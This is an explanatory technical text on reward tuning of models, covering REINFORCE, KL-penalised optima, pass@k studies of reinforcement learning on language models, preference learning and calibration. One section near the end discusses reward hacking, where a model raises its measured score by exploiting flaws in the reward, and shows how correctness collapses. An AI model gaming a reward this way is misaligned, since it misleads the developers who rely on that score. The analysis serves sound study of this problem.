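Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$. Reward tuning maximizes the expected reward of a sample from the model,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,V(y\mid x),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward of an output, as before. With an output reward, $V$ is the reward itself. With a label-matching reward, comparing $y$ with one answer from the data gives an unbiased estimate of $V$.

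The sum has far too many terms to compute, but since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[V(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Training can therefore sample an output, measure its reward, and change the output's log-probability in proportion to that reward. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. It needs only the value of the reward, so the reward can come from a program or a person. Likelihood training updates log-probabilities in the same way, but it uses outputs from the data and weights them all equally.

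If all rewards are positive, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every output it samples, and good outputs gain on bad ones only because they get larger pushes. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward makes the steps less noisy. The baseline must not depend on the sampled output, so that its expected contribution is $b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$ and the average step stays the same.

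In the two-symbol example with per-symbol reward, samples from the true distribution have an average reward of 0.542. Subtracting this baseline leaves $+0.098$ for 10, $-0.082$ for 11 and $-0.002$ for 00. Training therefore shifts probability to 10, mainly from 11. The sequence 01 has probability zero, so the model never samples it and its reward doesn't affect training.

### Where the training ends up

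For each input, $J$ is an average of the values $V$, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest value. If the model can represent any distribution, it therefore maximizes $J$ by putting all its probability on outputs with the highest expected reward. Greedy decoding then returns one of these outputs, because every other output has probability zero.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model $q$ and maximize

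$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)V(y\mid x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

Rearranging the terms turns this into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z,\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,e^{V(y\mid x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for people influenced by both habit and reward. The original model takes the place of habit, and a smaller $\beta$ now means more influence for the reward.

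The next table applies the formula to the two-symbol example with per-symbol reward, starting from a perfect model.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of 11 / 10 / 00 | Greedy output | Mode | Expected reward of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.32 / 0.28 / 0.40 | 11 | 00 | 0.542 |
| 1 | 0.29 / 0.31 / 0.40 | 10 | 00 | 0.547 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 / 0.43 / 0.37 | 10 | 10 | 0.567 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.82 / 0.16 | 10 | 10 | 0.620 |

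Greedy decoding always starts with 1 here, so it returns the best output, 10, when 10 is more probable than 11. That requires $0.28\,e^{0.64/\beta}>0.32\,e^{0.46/\beta}$, or $\beta$ below about 1.35. To be the mode, 10 must also be more probable than 00, which requires $\beta$ below about 0.28.

At $\beta=1$ the probabilities have barely changed, and sampling gets only 0.005 more reward than before. Greedy decoding gets 0.18 more, because the small change reverses which of two next tokens is more probable.

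With the penalty, the tuned model cannot produce an output that had zero probability under the original model. In the earlier example, the answers 110, 101 and 011 have the same expected reward, so tuning a perfect model changes nothing, and the best output, 111, keeps a probability of zero. Neural networks give every output some probability, but training may never sample an output whose probability is tiny.

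### The same models before and after tuning

Pinto and colleagues ran the clearest test, because they decoded greedily both before and after tuning. They trained computer vision models by maximum likelihood and then tuned them with REINFORCE. For most tasks they drew two outputs per image, using one for the gradient step and the reward of the other as the baseline.

| Task | Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
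|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Mean average precision | 39.2% | 54.3% |
| Object detection | Average recall | 54.4% | 68.4% |
| Panoptic segmentation | Panoptic quality | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Captioning, smaller model | CIDEr | 120.0 | 134.5 |
| Captioning, larger model | CIDEr | 121.7 | 138.7 |
| Colourisation | Colourfulness | 0.41 | 1.79 |

In object detection, a model draws a box around each object and names it. Mean average precision depends on the whole test set, so it could not be used as a reward for single images. Instead, the reward gave the model credit for each object it found, with a deduction for duplicate boxes, and ordinary supervised training taught it how confident to be in each box. REINFORCE therefore does not account for the whole gain in mean average precision. Tuning on a recall reward alone raised recall, the share of objects found, by 14 percentage points.

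A detector of the same size, trained by likelihood with several hand-designed adjustments, had reached a mean average precision of 47.1%. In panoptic segmentation, which assigns each pixel to an object or a background region, the tuned model slightly outperformed an untuned model that scored 45.8% at 2.5 times the resolution.

The colourfulness reward multiplies the share of vividly coloured pixels by a measure of how varied the hues are. After only 1,000 training steps, the vivid share had risen from 0.46 to 0.97 and the variety measure from 1.03 to 1.84. Fitting the photographs better would not have had this effect, because they are less colourful than this. The reward does not measure whether the colours are plausible, so longer training might have made the pictures garish.

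For captions, they also tested whether searching more thoroughly for probable outputs could replace tuning. The reward was CIDEr, which scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with several human captions, giving common sequences less weight. They drew up to 10,000 captions per image from the untuned model and kept the most probable one. That caption's reward rose with the number of samples but stayed well below the tuned model's.

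Pools of more than about 100 samples contained captions that scored better than the tuned model's, but probability did not identify them. A poor search for the mode is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, but the experiment does not show whether the model or the decision rule caused them. MBR decoding with CIDEr as the reward would have helped to answer that, and might have recovered part of the gain without further training.

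### Earlier attempts in translation and speech

Reward tuning had given less convincing results in translation. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a model by maximum likelihood and then on a mixture of expected reward and log-likelihood. The reward was a variant of BLEU for single sentences and was based on shared sequences of one to four tokens. The baseline was the average reward of 15 samples.

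Tuning raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 for English–German. Human raters compared groups of eight English–French models with and without tuning on 500 sentences, using a scale from 0 to 6. Tuning raised the groups' BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44, compared with 4.82 for human translations. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample or the improvement may have been too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value. They left reward tuning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

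Their results also show that a better decoder and reward tuning can fix the same problem. Plain beam search favours short translations, so they adjusted its scores for length and for source words left untranslated. On the English–French development set, the best adjustments raised the untuned model's BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, but the tuned model's only from 32.0 to 32.2. Tuning therefore added 1.7 points with plain beam search and 0.8 with the adjusted decoder.

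*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) brings the reward into likelihood training without sampling from the model. It replaces each correct answer $y$ with a random output $\hat y$, drawn with probability proportional to $e^{r(\hat y,y)/\tau}$, and trains the model to predict these outputs by maximum likelihood. Outputs with higher reward are more likely to be drawn, so the training data now contain information about which mistakes matter.

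In the two-symbol example with per-symbol reward, greedy decoding from a model that fits the altered answers perfectly gives the best output, 10, when $\tau$ is above about 0.22. The mode is 10 only when $\tau$ is above about 0.51. For large $\tau$, $e^{r/\tau}$ is close to $1+r/\tau$, so averaging over the correct answers ranks outputs by expected reward. But the outputs' probabilities are then nearly equal, so a small error in the model can change the ranking.

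Norouzi and colleagues likewise found that intermediate values of $\tau$ worked best. On TIMIT, a set of speech recordings, the share of wrongly recognized speech sounds fell from 22.2% to 19.9% at $\tau=0.9$, although training at that setting altered almost every answer. In English–French translation, average BLEU rose from 36.50 to 36.91. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) interprets this method in terms of decision theory.

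### Does reinforcement learning teach language models new solutions?

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches the model new solutions or mostly makes it choose better among solutions it could already produce.

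Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on the reward. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k=128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

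Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. For each model, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible.

Pass@$k$ can drop even when training works as intended. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two kinds of problem, and answer A is correct for 60% of the problems and answer B for the other 40%. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it solves 52% of the problems with one attempt and nearly all of them with 64 attempts. The reward-optimal model for a single attempt always answers A, so it solves 60% of the problems however many attempts it gets.

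Training may also reduce variety by more than this. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that both rewards and penalties tend to favour the most probable next token. The model samples that token most often, so positive updates raise its probability most. When a penalty lowers the probability of another token, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that are already probable. But loss of variety did not fully explain the results in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped only slightly. A small KL penalty, which we might expect to preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

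*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the loss mainly in problems that the base model rarely solves. The usual algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of a small group of answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward gradient is zero if every answer in the group is wrong. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Training then rarely reinforces the correct solution, and updates from other problems can make that solution even rarer.

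Cai and colleagues overcame this limit with some help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they selected ten problems that the model first solved after little more than 32 attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. They trained it on the teacher's worked solutions to these problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the limit can be raised, but the new information may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@$k$ at every $k$.

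Token-level studies suggest that training on the reward makes small but important changes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model, and rarely promotes very unlikely ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much such changes matter. They sampled text from a base model, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's token. The table compares this hybrid with other ways of decoding the base model, including power sampling, which favours outputs with a high total probability. The tests use 30 problems from each year of AIME, a mathematics competition.

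| Model and test | Base, greedy | Base, sampling | Base, power sampling | Hybrid | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
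| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 25.4% | 26.3% |

On 120 AIME problems from four years, the 4-billion-parameter hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% by itself. Keeping that opening and using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement recovered only about half of the gain. The gain therefore depended on which tokens the trained model chose, not only on removing randomness.

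The hybrid also did better when both models had 256 attempts, solving 67.5% of problems compared with the trained model's 61.4%. Much of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy is therefore possible without the same loss of variety, although the hybrid has to run both models at every step.

If reinforcement learning only concentrated probability on outputs that were already probable, power sampling should have recovered more of the gain. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) tested this more directly by using reinforcement learning either to raise the task reward or to sharpen the model's own distribution. Training on the task reward was consistently better, while training for sharpness helped at first but later collapsed. The reward therefore supplies information about which plausible outputs are correct. These experiments use small models and a limited number of attempts, so it remains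 open whether longer training can also produce solutions that the base model could not produce at all.

### When the reward comes from likelihood training too

For many tasks no program can check the output, so developers learn a reward from human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, and the probability that they prefer $a$ to $b$ is modeled as $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward model and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Developers fit $r$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then tune the language model on $r$ with reinforcement learning. A simpler method skips the reward model and fits the language model's probabilities directly to the comparisons.

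*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that the two methods have the same optimum under ideal conditions. If a language model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{r}$, then $\log\pi(a)-\log\pi(b)=r(a)-r(b)$, because the normalizing constant cancels. The best-fitting language model therefore corresponds to the best-fitting reward. The proof requires that both methods can represent the same set of rewards, that optimization is exact, and that the reinforcement learning step also rewards randomness, so that it does not put all the probability on one output.

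The two-stage method nevertheless did better in Swamy and colleagues' experiments on text summarization, where both methods used the same data, starting model and optimizer. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of data. They suggest that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a good reward model needs fewer examples. The second stage would then only have to search among language models that do well on a fairly simple reward.

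If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. With two-word summaries, the second stage added at most about one point. It added nothing when the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, since predicting that reward requires knowing what the human wrote. A reward model much smaller than the language model selected summaries about as well as a larger one. These results support the explanation for summarization but do not establish it for other tasks.

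### Lost probabilities

A tuned model's probabilities reflect the reward as well as the data. Suppose a classifier predicts the true probabilities of two classes, 0.55 and 0.45, and we then tune it on accuracy with $\beta=0.1$. The formula for $\pi^*$ raises the first probability to 0.77, or to 0.99 if $\beta=0.02$.

This makes it harder to use the model for another reward. In the earlier medical example, the patient had a 0.2 probability of disease, and treatment was worthwhile whenever that probability exceeded $1/11$. Tuning on accuracy with $\beta=0.1$ would lower the model's probability of disease to about 0.0006, so applying the threshold rule would wrongly send the patient home. In the two-symbol example, a model fully tuned for per-symbol reward always returns 10. No decoding rule can then recover 00, the best output for exact match, because the model gives it probability zero.

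Calibration can survive if the reward is chosen to preserve it. Antunes and colleagues discuss a reward of $c_k-\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the probability that the model gave to its sampled answer $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose REINFORCE treats this reward as a fixed number at each step. The model samples answer $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and $\pi_k\nabla\log\pi_k=\nabla\pi_k$, so the average step is

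$$\sum_k(c_k-\pi_k)\,\nabla\pi_k=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_k(c_k-\pi_k)^2.$$

The last sum is the Brier score, whose expected value is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. In the example above, the model would settle at 0.55. Antunes and colleagues point out that when the correct label is known, training directly on such a score reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen answer was right.

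### When the reward is wrong

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. Pinto and colleagues warn that their method offers no protection against it. The linear objective encourages it, because an output whose score is even slightly too high can receive all the probability.

In the earlier best-of-$N$ example, 10% of outputs were correct and scored 0.9, 0.1% were wrong but scored 1, and all others scored 0. The next table shows the effect of tuning on these scores with different penalties.

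| Penalty $\beta$ | Average score | Share of outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As the penalty shrinks, the average score keeps rising, but the share of correct outputs rises and then collapses. Developers therefore need a separate measure of quality, such as the human ratings that Wu and colleagues collected, to decide when to stop reducing the penalty. A likelihood-trained model with the wrong decision rule has a similar problem, but changing the rule is enough to correct it, whereas a tuned model may need retraining.

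### Fit the distribution first, or train on the reward?

Training directly on the reward is not always the better use of data, even when the reward is correct. Suppose the answers are waiting times from an exponential distribution with an unknown mean $\mu$, and the reward is the negative absolute error. The best guess is the median, $\mu\ln2$. Likelihood training estimates $\mu$ by the average of $n$ observed times, so its guess is that average times $\ln2$. Direct training chooses the $\mu$ whose median has the smallest absolute error on the data, so its guess is the sample median.

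Both guesses approach the best one as $n$ grows. For large samples, the expected regret is about $0.24\,\mu/n$ for the likelihood method and $0.50\,\mu/n$ for direct training, so direct training needs about twice as much data to do equally well. This is because the likelihood method uses the exact size of every observation, while the sample median depends mostly on which observations lie above or below the middle.

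If the exponential assumption is wrong, direct training can do better than likelihood training. Suppose every waiting time is exactly 10 minutes. Likelihood training estimates a mean of 10 and predicts $10\ln2\approx6.9$, so it is off by 3.1 minutes however much data it has. Direct training predicts 10 and makes no error. Similarly, the earlier one-parameter classifier had an error rate of 70% after likelihood training, when 30% was possible.

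*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves a general form of this result for a broad class of nonlinear decision problems. If the model family contains the true distribution and there is enough data, fitting the distribution and then choosing the best decision under it gives lower regret than choosing the parameters to maximize reward. It is also no more likely to exceed any given level of regret. If the family does not contain the true distribution, choosing the parameters to maximize reward is better.

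Language models generally fall into the second case, which favours some training on the reward. But the theorem assumes that both methods use the same data, whereas developers have vast amounts of text for likelihood training and far fewer reliable rewards.

Likelihood training also makes reward tuning feasible. Pinto and colleagues expect that REINFORCE would most likely fail on their tasks when started from an untrained model. Their captioning model chooses from about 30,000 tokens at each step, so random guessing would produce a particular ten-token caption about once in $6\times10^{44}$ attempts. After likelihood training, good captions were common enough for REINFORCE to sample them and make them more probable.
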